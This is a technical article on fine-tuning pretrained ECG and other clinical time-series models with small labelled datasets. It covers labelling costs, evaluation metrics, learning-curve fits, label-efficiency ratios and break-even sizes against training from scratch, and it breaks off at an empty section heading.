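# Fine-tuning pretrained clinical time-series models on small datasets: how many labelled records are needed, and what happens at other hospitals

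## What is fine-tuning a clinical model, and what is it compared with?

Fine-tuning a clinical model means taking a model already trained on a large collection of patient recordings and continuing its training on a smaller labelled set, usually from one hospital. The alternative is for the hospital to train its own model from scratch. For example, a hospital might want to detect Brugada syndrome, a rare inherited heart condition that can cause sudden death, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome*, Saleh, Hadadi and colleagues (2026) used 704 ECGs from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, one per patient. Of these, 176 came from patients with Brugada syndrome, 176 showed a conduction fault that can look like it, and 352 were normal. To simulate a shortage of data, they trained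 on only a quarter of the set, or 176 ECGs, of which about 44 were Brugada cases.

A hospital in that position can download a published model such as ECG-FM, which McKeen, Masood and colleagues (2025) trained on 1.4 million ECG segments and released for others to adapt. ECG-FM has 90.9 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output for a recording. The hospital can instead build a smaller network and train it on the 176 ECGs alone.

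### The recordings and their labels

A clinical time series is a sequence of measurements from one patient in time order. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) has 12 leads, each recording the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. At 500 readings a second per lead, a ten-second ECG contains 60,000 numbers. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. A photoplethysmogram (PPG), or pulse-wave signal, uses light to track blood volume under the skin, as a smartwatch does, and movement sensors record acceleration. Intensive care data are less frequent and less regular: vital signs every few minutes, laboratory values a few times a day, and drug doses whenever staff change them. To combine such records from several hospitals in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024) had to place them on a common time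 grid of 5 or 60 minutes, fill in missing values, and reconcile recording formats and treatment policies that differ between hospitals and countries. Site shift is the combination of such differences with those in patients, devices and labelling habits.

A label is the answer the model should give for a recording, such as the rhythm a cardiologist reads from an ECG or whether a patient's kidneys failed within two days. Some labels are cheap. D3rx's *CPT Code 93010*, a billing reference, puts the 2026 Medicare payment for reading one ECG at $8.35, so 500 readings would cost about $4,200. Others cost more because they need a second examination, such as a complete echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that shows how well the heart pumps. Medicare pays $197.85 for one in 2026, according to the American Society of Echocardiography's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Comparison of Final CY2025 Rates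 for Echocardiography* (2025), so 500 new labels would cost about $99,000. Developers usually avoid this expense by reusing scans that doctors ordered anyway. McKeen and colleagues, for example, paired each ECG with an echocardiogram report from within seven days. Reusing scans restricts the labelled set to patients whose doctors had a reason to order one.

Labelling also takes staff time. Sleep technicians score every half-minute of a night's recording by eye, which takes two to three hours per night, and experienced scorers agree with one another only about 83% of the time, as Chen, Pruett and Scullin (2026) note in *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights*. In a case study in *Automating Weak Label Generation for Data Programming with Clinicians in the Loop* (2024), labelling 3,625 bedside-monitor alarms took roughly 55 hours, at 54 seconds each. Expert labelling is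 impractical for the largest public ECG collection, which has more than ten million recordings, and Clifford (2026) warns in *From PhysioNet to foundation models* that labels from an algorithm or a single expert build that labeller's biases into the model.

In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues (2026) used both expert and weak labels at Amsterdam University Medical Center. Six physicians labelled 600 ten-second ECG segments, two physicians to each segment, and a senior cardiology clinician settled disputes. For training, the researchers used weak labels, which come from routine paperwork without an expert looking at the signal. They matched nurses' hourly notes on heart rhythm to ECG segments recorded within a minute of the note, producing 8,500 labelled segments from 119 patients.

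A count of labelled records is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to segments, ECGs or patients. The 8,500 Amsterdam segments come from fewer people than the 176 ECGs in the small Zhongshan training set, and segments from one patient repeat much of the same information. For rare diseases, the tighter limit is often the number of positive cases, which is 44 in the Brugada example.

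### Which weights change

In each training step, the software compares the network's output with the correct answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Pretraining does this on a large dataset before the hospital's own records are used, and it takes two forms.

Supervised pretraining uses labels for a different task. Saleh and colleagues pretrained one network on 19,472 ECGs to distinguish normal recordings from right bundle branch block, a conduction fault that mimics Brugada syndrome, because they expected detecting the two conditions to require similar features. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (2024) describes ECGFounder, which was pretrained on a far larger dataset with labels in 150 categories.

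Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, because the training targets come from the recording itself. For ECG-FM, McKeen and colleagues hid about half of the internal pieces into which the network cuts a signal and trained it to pick the true hidden piece out of a set of decoys. At the same time, they trained it to produce similar internal summaries for two neighbouring five-second stretches of one ECG, and dissimilar summaries for stretches that did not belong together. A foundation model is pretrained on broad data, often without labels, so that it can be adapted to many tasks. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compares eight ECG foundation models, which have between 3.8 million and 97.2 million weights.

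With a pretrained model in hand, the hospital has to decide how much of it to alter.

| Approach | Starting weights | Weights that change on the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Random | All |
| Full fine-tuning | Pretrained, with a new output layer | All |
| Head-only tuning | Pretrained, with a new output layer | The output layer only |
| Unadapted use | Pretrained, with the existing output layer | None |

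Head-only tuning is called linear probing when the new layer is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features. ECG-FM summarises a recording in 768 features, so a linear output layer has about 770 weights for each yes-or-no label, while full fine-tuning updates all 90.9 million weights in the model. Saleh and colleagues took an intermediate approach, training the output layer and the last two blocks before it while freezing the rest of the network. Sigfstead, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias*, tried linear probing, full fine-tuning, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Training the output layer first is meant to keep early updates from distorting the pretrained features.

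Researchers also use linear probing to rank pretrained models. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) does this because one linear layer is easy to train in the same way for every model, whereas the best settings for full fine-tuning differ between models and take a lot of computing to find. The ranking compares the models' features fairly, but it can mislead a reader deciding what to do with 300 ECGs, because it doesn't show the performance a hospital would reach by carefully adapting the whole network.

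### Overfitting and the division of patients

A network with 90.9 million weights and 176 training ECGs has more than half a million weights for every recording. It can overfit, scoring almost perfectly on those 176 by fitting their incidental features, such as the electrical noise of one machine, and then doing badly on new patients. Freezing weights limits overfitting, and so does a low learning rate. McKeen and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for training the same network from scratch.

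To detect overfitting, developers divide the labelled records into a training set, used to update the weights, a validation set, used to choose settings and decide when to stop, and a test set, held back for the final score. They have to divide by patient, because two ECGs from one person resemble each other and a model trained on one can get the other right by recognising the person. Sigfstead and colleagues divided 1,344 ECGs from 645 patients at 13 Canadian centres in this way, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They did not divide by centre, because some sets would have been too small and some patients had recordings from several centres. Their test therefore measures performance on new patients at hospitals that also supplied training data. The test set is also small. It would include about 18 of their 121 patients with arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy,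 an inherited heart muscle disease, and moving one of them from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC for that disease by more than 0.05.

Validation records take as much work to label as training records, but studies of small datasets do not always count them. When McKeen and colleagues cut the training set to 1% of its size, they kept the whole validation set and used it to choose the best version of each model. The original split was 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test, so the "1%" model had about twelve labelled validation records for every training record. A hospital with only the training records could not have chosen the best version as reliably.

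### AUROC, AUPRC and the share of patients with the condition

Most of the evidence is reported as AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Studies with many labels usually report the average AUROC across them, called macro-AUROC. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where recall is the share of true cases that the model flags and precision is the share of flagged patients who are true cases. Researchers commonly approximate AUPRC by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values calculated at the rank of each true case.

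AUROC and average precision behave differently when the condition becomes rarer. Suppose a model ranks eight patients, and the two who are ill come second and fourth. The higher-ranked ill patient is above five of the six healthy patients and the other is above four, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Precision is 1/2 at the first ill patient and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.50. If each healthy patient is replaced by ten with the same score, the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well, and the AUROC is still 0.75. But the ill patients now rank 11th and 22nd, so precision is 1/11 at each of them and average precision falls to about 0.09.

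| | 2 ill of 8 | 2 ill of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Average precision by chance | 0.25 | 0.03 |

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give the general relation. Let $t$ run over the scores of the patients who have the condition, let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of healthy patients who score above $t$, and let $P(f>t)$ be the share of all patients who do. Then

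$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{healthy})\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(f>t)}\right].$$

Only the second formula includes the share of healthy patients. Dividing average precision by its chance level gives what *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) calls the enrichment ratio, which still depends on that share. In the example, the ratio is 2.0 for the small group and 2.8 for the large one, even though the ranking is the same.

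This matters a lot for rare diseases. People with Brugada syndrome make up 25% of the Zhongshan set but perhaps 1 in 5,000 people worldwide. A test that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would have a precision of 73% in the Zhongshan set. In the general population, it would raise more than 600 false alarms for each case it caught. An AUPRC from one hospital is therefore not a reliable guide to the AUPRC at another, and a drop between two hospitals may only reflect a lower proportion of sick patients.

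AUROC avoids that problem but doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing all of a model's risk estimates by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, though every estimate would then be badly wrong. They recommend reporting a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed rates, alongside every AUROC. Few comparisons of fine-tuning include one.

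### Fine-tuned against what?

Papers on clinical fine-tuning often conflate three comparisons. One compares the fine-tuned model with a model trained from scratch on the same records. Most claims that fine-tuning reduces the number of labels needed rest on this comparison, and its result depends heavily on which from-scratch model is used. Using the same network with random starting weights isolates the effect of pretraining, since in McKeen and colleagues' version only the starting weights and the learning rate differ. But a hospital with 176 ECGs would not choose to train a network of 90.9 million weights from scratch. Its realistic alternative is a compact network that suits small datasets. Al-Masud and colleagues left out from-scratch transformers, the type of network ECG-FM uses, because they performed poorly, and instead used S4, a design with 2.2 million weights. *CODE-II* includes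 both kinds of from-scratch model. The break-even size, the number of labelled records at which training from scratch catches up, will normally be larger when the from-scratch model is weaker.

The fine-tuned model can also be compared with the pretrained model before any local training. This is only possible if the pretrained model already has an output for the condition, and a purely self-supervised model has none. Galanty and colleagues could do it because a public version of ECG-FM, which its developers had fine-tuned on records from a Boston hospital, already had an output layer for heart rhythms. A frozen network with a new, locally trained classifier is sometimes treated as "unadapted", although it has used local labels. *Foundation models enable wearable signal screening for cardiovascular disease* separates the two cases, using one pulse-wave model with no local training and another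 that fed a small classifier fitted on local patients.

The remaining comparison is between performance at the tuning hospital and performance elsewhere. An external test uses patients from a hospital or population that contributed nothing to the fine-tuning. The literature uses the word "external" more loosely. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) lists a Toronto dataset as external validation for ECG-FM. The Toronto records were absent from pretraining, but McKeen and colleagues fine-tuned on Toronto patients before testing on other Toronto patients, so the result concerns the tuning hospital. Whether a test set is external also depends on the model. The 600 expert-labelled Amsterdam segments are an external test for the model that Galanty and colleagues fine-tuned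 on public data alone, but an internal test for the model they also trained on the nurses' labels.

Some invented AUROC values show how far the three can diverge:

| Model | Tuning hospital | Another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Pretrained, unadapted | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.79 |

At the home hospital, the fine-tuned model scores 0.04 higher than the model trained from scratch and 0.08 higher than the unadapted pretrained model. At the other hospital, it still scores 0.05 higher than the model trained from scratch, but 0.04 lower than the unadapted model. That last gap is forgetting, a loss of performance on data the model used to handle well, and it can't be measured without the unadapted model's scores in the middle row. The fine-tuned model's drop from 0.88 at home to 0.79 at the other hospital is not itself evidence of forgetting, because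 the other hospital's patients may be harder to classify.

The number of labelled records needed depends on what the fine-tuned model is compared with. Fine-tuning can beat training from scratch up to some maximum number of records, because the from-scratch model gains from every added record and the advantage of pretraining tends to shrink towards the break-even size. To beat the unadapted model, fine-tuning needs some minimum number of records, since the unadapted model's score stays the same however many labels the hospital collects. For patients at other hospitals there may be no such number, because more records from the tuning hospital could raise or lower the fine-tuned model's score there, and finding out which requires an external test at each training-set size.

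## How is the saving in labelled records measured?

Comparing two models trained on 500 records each does not show which would be better with 5,000. To find the break-even size, researchers need a learning curve for each model, which plots test performance against the number of labelled training records.

### The learning-curve experiment

The experiment starts from a labelled dataset much larger than a small hospital would have. Researchers set some patients aside as a test set. From the remaining patients they draw a series of subsets, usually halving the size each time, and train every model afresh on each subset. They then score every trained model on the same test set.

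The subsets should be nested, so that the 500-record set contains the whole 250-record set. Otherwise, a jump between two points on the curve may come from swapping in easier patients rather than from adding records.

With a small training set, the result of a single run is noisy because a few unusual patients can change it. The result also depends on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training records. A careful study therefore repeats the whole procedure over several draws of training records and several seeds, and reports the spread. Many studies only bootstrap the test set, rescoring the finished networks on random resamples of the test patients. This takes little compute, but it doesn't measure how different the network would have been with a different set of 250 training records.

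The saving in labels is the horizontal distance between two curves on the plot, which is the difference in records needed to reach the same AUROC. The vertical distance is the difference in AUROC at the same number of records. Learning curves flatten as records accumulate, so in the flat part a small vertical gap can correspond to thousands of records.

### The fitted curve and the ratio

Researchers usually train at no more than ten sizes and fit a smooth curve through the results. A common choice describes the error, here 1 minus the macro-AUROC, as

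$$\text{error}(N) = C\,N^{-a} + L_0,$$

where $N$ is the number of training records. $L_0$ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited records. $C$ sets the size of the part that more records can remove, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it shrinks. With $a = 0.2$, doubling the records multiplies the removable part by $2^{-0.2}$, or 0.87. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) uses the same combination of power laws and a floor for fine-tuned image models.

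Let the subscript $s$ mark the curve of the model trained from scratch and $p$ that of the pretrained model. The number of records $N^*$ with which the pretrained model matches a from-scratch model trained on $N$ records is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{C_s N^{-a_s} + L_s - L_p}{C_p}\right)^{-1/a_p}.$$

The label efficiency ratio is $r = N^*/N$. A ratio of 0.25 means that the pretrained model needs a quarter of the labels. The break-even size is the $N$ at which the two curves meet and $r$ equals 1.

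*How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (2020) defines the utility of pretraining as the number of extra labels a from-scratch model needs to match a fine-tuned one, divided by the number the fine-tuned model used. This equals $1/r - 1$, so a ratio of 0.25 is a utility of 3. If the from-scratch model would never catch up, however many labels it had, the utility is infinite and there is no break-even size. The paper also describes two cases in which it does catch up. Both models may reach the same plateau, the pretrained one with fewer labels, or the from-scratch model may catch up while both are still improving.

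### The EchoNext curves

Al-Masud and colleagues ran a learning-curve experiment on EchoNext, a public dataset for predicting echocardiogram findings from ECGs. The ECGs come from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, and the labels come from echocardiogram reports (Elias and Finer, 2026, *EchoNext*). For example, a heart counts as positive for reduced pumping function if it pumps out 45% or less of the blood in its main chamber with each beat.

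The standard training set has 72,475 ECGs from 26,218 patients, according to the supplement to *ECG-LLM Foundation Model for ECG-Based Cardiac Reasoning*. The validation set has 4,626 ECGs and the test set 5,442, each with one ECG per patient. The test patients came from the same institution as the training patients, so the experiment measures the saving in labelled records only at that institution.

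Al-Masud and colleagues repeatedly halved the training and validation sets, down to 1/128 of their full size, which left about 566 training ECGs and 36 validation ECGs. They balanced each subset by diagnosis, age and sex, and kept only the labels with more than 10,000 cases. They bootstrapped the test set but don't describe drawing the training subsets more than once.

They fine-tuned three pretrained models:

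- ECGFounder, a convolutional network with 33.8 million weights, pretrained with labels.
- ECG-JEPA, a transformer with 87.2 million weights, pretrained on about 174,000 ECGs to predict its own internal summary of hidden stretches.
- ECG-CPC, which the team built itself. It has only 3.8 million weights and learned from 10.7 million ECGs by picking the true next stretch of a signal from a set of decoys.

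The baseline was the compact S4 network trained from scratch. The team also trained ECGFounder and ECG-CPC from random weights. Its fitted curves were:

| Model | $C$ | $a$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, from scratch | 0.677 | 0.206 | 0.089 |
| ECGFounder, from scratch | 0.887 | 0.270 | 0.120 |
| ECG-CPC, from scratch | 0.501 | 0.101 | 0 |
| ECGFounder, pretrained | 0.462 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| ECG-JEPA, pretrained | 0.402 | 0.083 | 0 |
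| ECG-CPC, pretrained | 0.463 | 0.104 | 0 |

For example, S4 with 1,000 records has an error of $0.677 \times 1000^{-0.206} + 0.089$, or 0.252, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.748. ECG-JEPA has the same error when $0.402 \times N^{-0.083} = 0.252$, which gives $N$ of about 276 records. The label efficiency ratio is therefore 276/1,000, or about 0.28. Al-Masud and colleagues give 0.27, and the difference comes from rounding.

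The next table repeats the calculation at other sizes. The ratios in the first four rows agree with the published ones to within 0.01, and the last row extends the calculation to 10,000 records.

| Records for S4 | AUROC of S4 | ECGFounder needs | ECG-JEPA needs | ECG-CPC needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.694 | 76 (0.30) | 27 (0.11) | 54 (0.21) |
| 500 | 0.723 | 201 (0.40) | 88 (0.18) | 139 (0.28) |
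| 1,000 | 0.748 | 510 (0.51) | 276 (0.28) | 345 (0.34) |
| 2,000 | 0.770 | 1,246 (0.62) | 816 (0.41) | 820 (0.41) |
| 10,000 | 0.809 | 8,406 (0.84) | 8,069 (0.81) | 5,104 (0.51) |

The saving shrinks steadily as the number of labelled records grows. Al-Masud and colleagues say in their abstract that foundation models improved label efficiency by 3.3 to 9 times, but both figures come from the row for 250 records, where the ratios are 0.30 and 0.11. At 2,000 records, the improvement is 1.6 to 2.5 times.

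The row for 250 records is also the least reliable, because the team trained no network on fewer than about 566 ECGs. The claim that ECG-JEPA matches S4 with 27 ECGs is extrapolated to about a twentieth of the smallest subset. For the rarer labels, 27 ECGs would include only three or four positive cases. The rows for 1,000 and 2,000 records are more reliable because the size of S4's training set is within the tested range, although ECG-JEPA's 276 records are still below it.

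S4 may not be the strongest from-scratch baseline at these sizes either. Below about 1,450 records, the fitted curve for ECG-CPC trained from random weights has a lower error than S4's. Pretrained ECG-CPC needs 100 records to match that network trained on 250, a ratio of 0.40, compared with 0.21 against S4. At 1,000 records the choice of baseline matters much less, with ratios of 0.38 against from-scratch ECG-CPC and 0.34 against S4.

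The pretraining method also affects how many labelled records are needed. Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026), in *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, pretrained one compact network in five ways on the same 11 million ECGs and repeated the EchoNext experiment. Their curve for contrastive predictive coding, the method behind ECG-CPC, is almost identical to the earlier one, with $C = 0.457$ and $a = 0.106$. It gives an AUROC of 0.780 with 1,000 labelled records. Data2vec, which trains the network to predict the internal signals of a slowly updated copy of itself, gives 0.758 with the same number of records and would need about 2,400 to reach 0.780.

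### Where the curves cross

The fitted curves of S4 and ECG-JEPA meet at about 22,000 records, where both have an AUROC of 0.825. By these fits, that is the break-even size, well within the experiment's maximum of 72,475 records. Yet Al-Masud and colleagues write that all the pretrained models kept a lower error than S4 throughout the range of training-set sizes.

The benchmark's other results fit better with the two curves crossing. In its main comparison, which used all the EchoNext training data and all 11 labels, S4 scored 0.819 and ECG-JEPA 0.817. The fitted curves also put S4 ahead by 0.002 at full size. These results suggest that S4 catches up with ECG-JEPA before all the training data are used, but they fit equally well with the two models being level at full size.

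The 22,000 figure is fragile because the two curves are almost parallel where they cross. If S4's error were 0.002 lower at every size, the crossing would move to about 13,000 records, and if it were 0.002 higher, to about 55,000. A different draw of training records could easily change the error by that much. The crossing is unreliable even though both curves fit their points closely, with $R^2$ (the share of the variation a curve explains) of 0.98 or more.

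The comparison gives no break-even size for the other two pretrained models, ECG-CPC and ECGFounder. ECG-CPC's lead over S4 is smallest near 34,000 records, at 0.011, and then grows. ECGFounder's fitted lead over S4 shrinks to 0.002 but never disappears, although ECGFounder scored 0.817 to S4's 0.819 in the main comparison. For ECGFounder, a difference too small to matter clinically therefore determines whether the break-even size is tens of thousands of records or does not exist.

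Part of the trouble is that the fits for ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC have a floor of practically zero, which would mean that enough labels lead to a perfect AUROC. That can't be right for EchoNext, since Elias and Finer warn that different readers measure the same echocardiogram differently, and no model can predict that disagreement from an ECG. S4's floor is 0.089, so ECG-JEPA's fitted curve must eventually beat S4's. The two curves cross a second time near 800,000 records, but this crossing is not credible because it depends on ECG-JEPA's near-zero floor.

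The exponents are hard to interpret for the same reason. Different combinations of parameters can give curves that pass through nearly the same points. Al-Masud and colleagues describe ECG-JEPA as learning quickly from few samples and then levelling off below ECG-CPC, but its fitted curve has the smallest exponent of the six and no floor, which implies slow improvement that never levels off.

Al-Masud and Strodthoff report more extreme fits. They fitted the same three-parameter form to performance against the number of *pretraining* records, using only five sizes. On one dataset, the fitted $C$ was 7,209, although an error can't exceed 1, and $R^2$ was still 0.98. On another, $R^2$ was 0.01. The fits to their label-efficiency curves on EchoNext are much better, with $R^2$ between 0.96 and 0.997, but four of the five again have a floor of zero.

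A different formula could also remove the crossing altogether. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the fine-tuning of a language model with 2.8 billion weights by

$$\text{loss} = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining data and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the multiplier in front of $f^{-\beta}$ and leaves the exponent and the floor $E$ alone. Suppose a from-scratch model followed the same curve with a larger multiplier. The label efficiency ratio would then be $(C_p/C_s)^{1/a}$, the same at every size, and the from-scratch model would never catch up. The paper's own view is that other formulas may well predict the data better. A break-even size is therefore most believable when both models were trained on either side of it, and least believable when it comes from extending two fitted curves.

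### Counting the records that pretraining replaces

Another approach counts the records that pretraining saves, without dividing by the total. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) introduced it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They measured how much more data a network of the same size would need, starting from random weights, to reach the fine-tuned network's loss (the quantity that training minimises). When there was little fine-tuning data, a power law described this amount well.

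Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, applied the idea to ECGs. They pretrained transformers of several sizes on up to 2.3 million ECGs with labels for six rhythm and conduction disorders. They then fine-tuned them on six new tasks and compared each with the same network started from random weights. Their law is

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\gamma_1}\,N^{\gamma_2},$$

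where $D_F$ is the number of fine-tuning records and $D_T$ the number of extra records that the from-scratch network would need. In this formula $N$ is the number of weights in the network and no longer the number of records. The label efficiency ratio follows as $D_F/(D_F + D_T)$.

The exponent $\gamma_1$ describes how the saving grows with the fine-tuning set. At exactly 1, the saving grows in proportion and the ratio stays constant. Li and colleagues found values well above 1 on three tasks close to the pretraining labels and well below 1 on EchoNext:

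| Task | $\gamma_1$ | Doubling the fine-tuning records multiplies the records saved by |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC2018 (nine rhythm and conduction classes) | 1.78 | 3.4 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo (rhythm and other conditions) | 2.59 | 6.0 |
| PTB-XL rhythm labels | 1.85 | 3.6 |
| EchoNext (structural heart disease) | 0.42 | 1.3 |

Suppose that fine-tuning on 500 records saves another 500, so the ratio is 0.50. If the exponent is 0.42, fine-tuning on 1,000 records saves about 670, and the ratio rises to 0.60. If the exponent is 1.78, it saves about 1,700, and the ratio falls to 0.37.

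The EchoNext exponent agrees with the other team's curves. ECG-JEPA needs 276 records to match S4 trained on 1,000, a saving of 724, and 816 records to match S4 trained on 2,000, a saving of 1,184. That is a local exponent of about 0.45, from a different pretrained model, baseline and measure of performance. So on a task far from the pretraining labels, the saving from pretraining seems to grow slowly in records and shrink as a share of the total.

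The exponents above 1 need more caution. Four of the nine CPSC2018 classes, including atrial fibrillation, are also among the six disorders that Li and colleagues used for pretraining, so some of the saving comes from reusing expert labels for the same diagnoses. The saving also can't keep growing this quickly for long. In the illustration above, with an exponent of 1.78, 5,000 fine-tuning records would save about 30,000, but CPSC2018 has only 6,877 ECGs.

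The estimates also have statistical weaknesses. Li and colleagues picked pairs of points at random from smoothed curves and fitted a straight line through their logarithms. Points from one smoothed curve are not independent measurements, so adding more of them adds little information.

A power law of this form has no break-even size, because $D_T$ is positive for every $D_F$. At a real break-even size the saving is zero, so the saving must rise, peak and then fall as $D_F$ grows. The power law can describe only the early part of that curve, so a hospital can't use it to find out when pretraining stops helping.

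The exponent for model size, $\gamma_2$, was negative on every task, so smaller pretrained models saved more records than larger ones. Li and colleagues compared each pretrained network with a from-scratch network of the same size, so a larger saving doesn't mean the smaller models were more accurate.

### What distorts a count

Comparing a fine-tuned model with a weak baseline inflates the saving most directly. In Li and colleagues' benchmark on EchoNext, transformers trained from scratch had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.75, while the best convolutional network trained from scratch reached 0.794. Fine-tuned ECG-FM scored 0.819, which beat the transformers by at least 0.066 but the convolutional network by only 0.025. S4 also scored 0.819 in Al-Masud and colleagues' benchmark, though the two teams may not have divided the ECGs in the same way. The data-replaced exponents all come from comparisons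 with transformers trained from scratch, so they are a poor guide to how many records a hospital would save if its alternative were a compact network.

A baseline model can also be too small for a fair comparison. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues found that self-supervised pretraining beat supervised training on new diagnoses. Li and colleagues criticise this comparison because the supervised model had only 1.51 million weights.

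Training from random weights may not be the realistic alternative to using a new pretrained model. *Exploring the Utility of Self-Supervised Pretraining Strategies* (2023) tested self-supervised pretraining for lung ultrasound and found a clear benefit over training from scratch when labels were few. The benefit mostly disappeared when both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. Similarly, the advertised saving in labelled records from a new ECG foundation model could mostly disappear when a hospital compares it with an older pretrained model.

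Unequal tuning can make the saving in labelled records look larger or smaller than it is. Li and colleagues followed the original developers' instructions for each foundation model and adjusted them for each dataset, but trained the from-scratch models with settings recommended by earlier benchmarks. This probably favoured the pretrained models. Al-Masud and colleagues trained every model with much the same settings, which can hurt a pretrained model that needs gentler fine-tuning. ECG-FM's AUROC on EchoNext was 0.772 in their study and 0.819 in Li and colleagues', which used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower for the pretrained layers. On curves this flat, a difference of 0.047 corresponds to thousands of labelled records.

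Leaving validation records out of the count can make a small saving look large. The EchoNext experiment avoided this by shrinking the validation set along with the training set, but McKeen and colleagues did not. In the worked example, ECG-JEPA needed 276 training records and S4 needed 1,000, a saving of 72%. Adding the full set of 4,626 validation records to both counts gives totals of 4,902 and 5,626, which reduces the saving to 13%.

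Shrinking the validation set also adds noise to the part of the curve that matters most to a small hospital. With 36 validation ECGs, the team chose the best of 100 rounds of training using four or five positive cases for the rarer labels. A small hospital would face the same noise, however.

Finally, many papers report percentages of the training data, which readers have to convert into numbers of records. *Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models* (2025) plots performance with 10% to 100% of the training data for a task with 71 diagnoses. The data appear to come from the public PTB-XL collection of 21,799 ECGs. If so, and if the usual 80% are used for training, 10% is about 1,740 ECGs, or ten times the Brugada training set in Shanghai. The plot shows the baseline only at 100% of the data, so readers can find how many records the new method needs to match the baseline's best result,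 but not how the ratio of records needed by the two methods changes with dataset size.

Percentages of full-data performance are a worse measure. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) does give patient numbers, from 100 to 12,726, and reports that 100 patients were enough to exceed 75% of the full-data macro-AUROC. But if the full-data AUROC were 0.80, guessing would achieve 62.5% of it, and 75% would be an AUROC of 0.60, which is little use for diagnosis. The study's finding that performance levelled off at about 6,363 patients is more useful to a hospital, because labelling more patients than that improved performance very little.

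## How many labelled ECGs are needed, and when does training from scratch catch up?

For common diagnoses from a standard ECG, training from scratch catches up with fine-tuning somewhere between 6,000 and about 20,000 labelled ECGs. The lower figure comes from *Transfer learning in ECG diagnosis* (Nguyen and Do, 2025), which fine-tuned networks pretrained on fewer than 7,000 ECGs. The upper figure comes from the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues, in which some of the strongest models were pretrained on 10.7 million ECGs.

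With fewer labels than that, pretraining usually helps, though not in every comparison. Weimann and Conrad (2021) reported an early positive result in *Transfer learning for ECG classification*, using about 2,000 to 6,400 single-lead recordings. Taconne, Marchetti and colleagues, in *From Population ECGs to Sports Screening*, had only about 470 athletes to train on, and their gain was not statistically significant. The main counterexample is *ExChanGeAI* (Bickmann, Plagwitz and colleagues, 2025), in which small networks trained from scratch on about 2,200 ECGs outscored pretrained models with a retrained output layer.

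In the next table, the gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the from-scratch model's score. Where papers give training sizes as percentages of PTB-XL, the table shows the number of ECGs, calculated from the dataset's usual training set of about 17,400.

| Study | Task | Pretraining data | Labelled ECGs | From-scratch baseline | Gain | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Do | Five diagnostic groups | 6,895 labelled ECGs | 500 to 9,000 | Same network | Largest at 500 | About 6,000 |
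| Weimann and Conrad | Atrial fibrillation, one lead | Wearable recordings from 11,000 patients | 2,130 to 6,400 | Same network | F1 +0.069 at 2,130, +0.048 at 6,400 | Above 6,400 |
| *CODE-II* | PTB-XL diagnoses | 2.7 million labelled ECGs | 870, 1,740 and 17,400 | Same network | AUROC +8.68% on average | Above 17,400 |
| Taconne and colleagues | Athletes who need more tests | About 21,500 labelled ECGs | About 470 | Same network | AUROC +0.05, not significant | Not tested |
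| Bickmann and colleagues | Several diagnostic tasks | Over 1 million ECGs | About 2,200 | Smaller networks | F1 −0.03, head-only tuning | Below 2,200 |
| Al-Masud and colleagues | Adult ECG reading, nine datasets | 10.7 million ECGs | 549 to 345,109, including test ECGs | S4 | AUROC about +0.05 at 3,441, none from 25,770 | Roughly 9,000 to 21,000 |
| Al-Masud and colleagues | Echocardiogram findings, ECG-JEPA | About 174,000 unlabelled ECGs | 566 to 72,475 | S4 | AUROC +0.026 at 1,000 | About 22,000, fragile |

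### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

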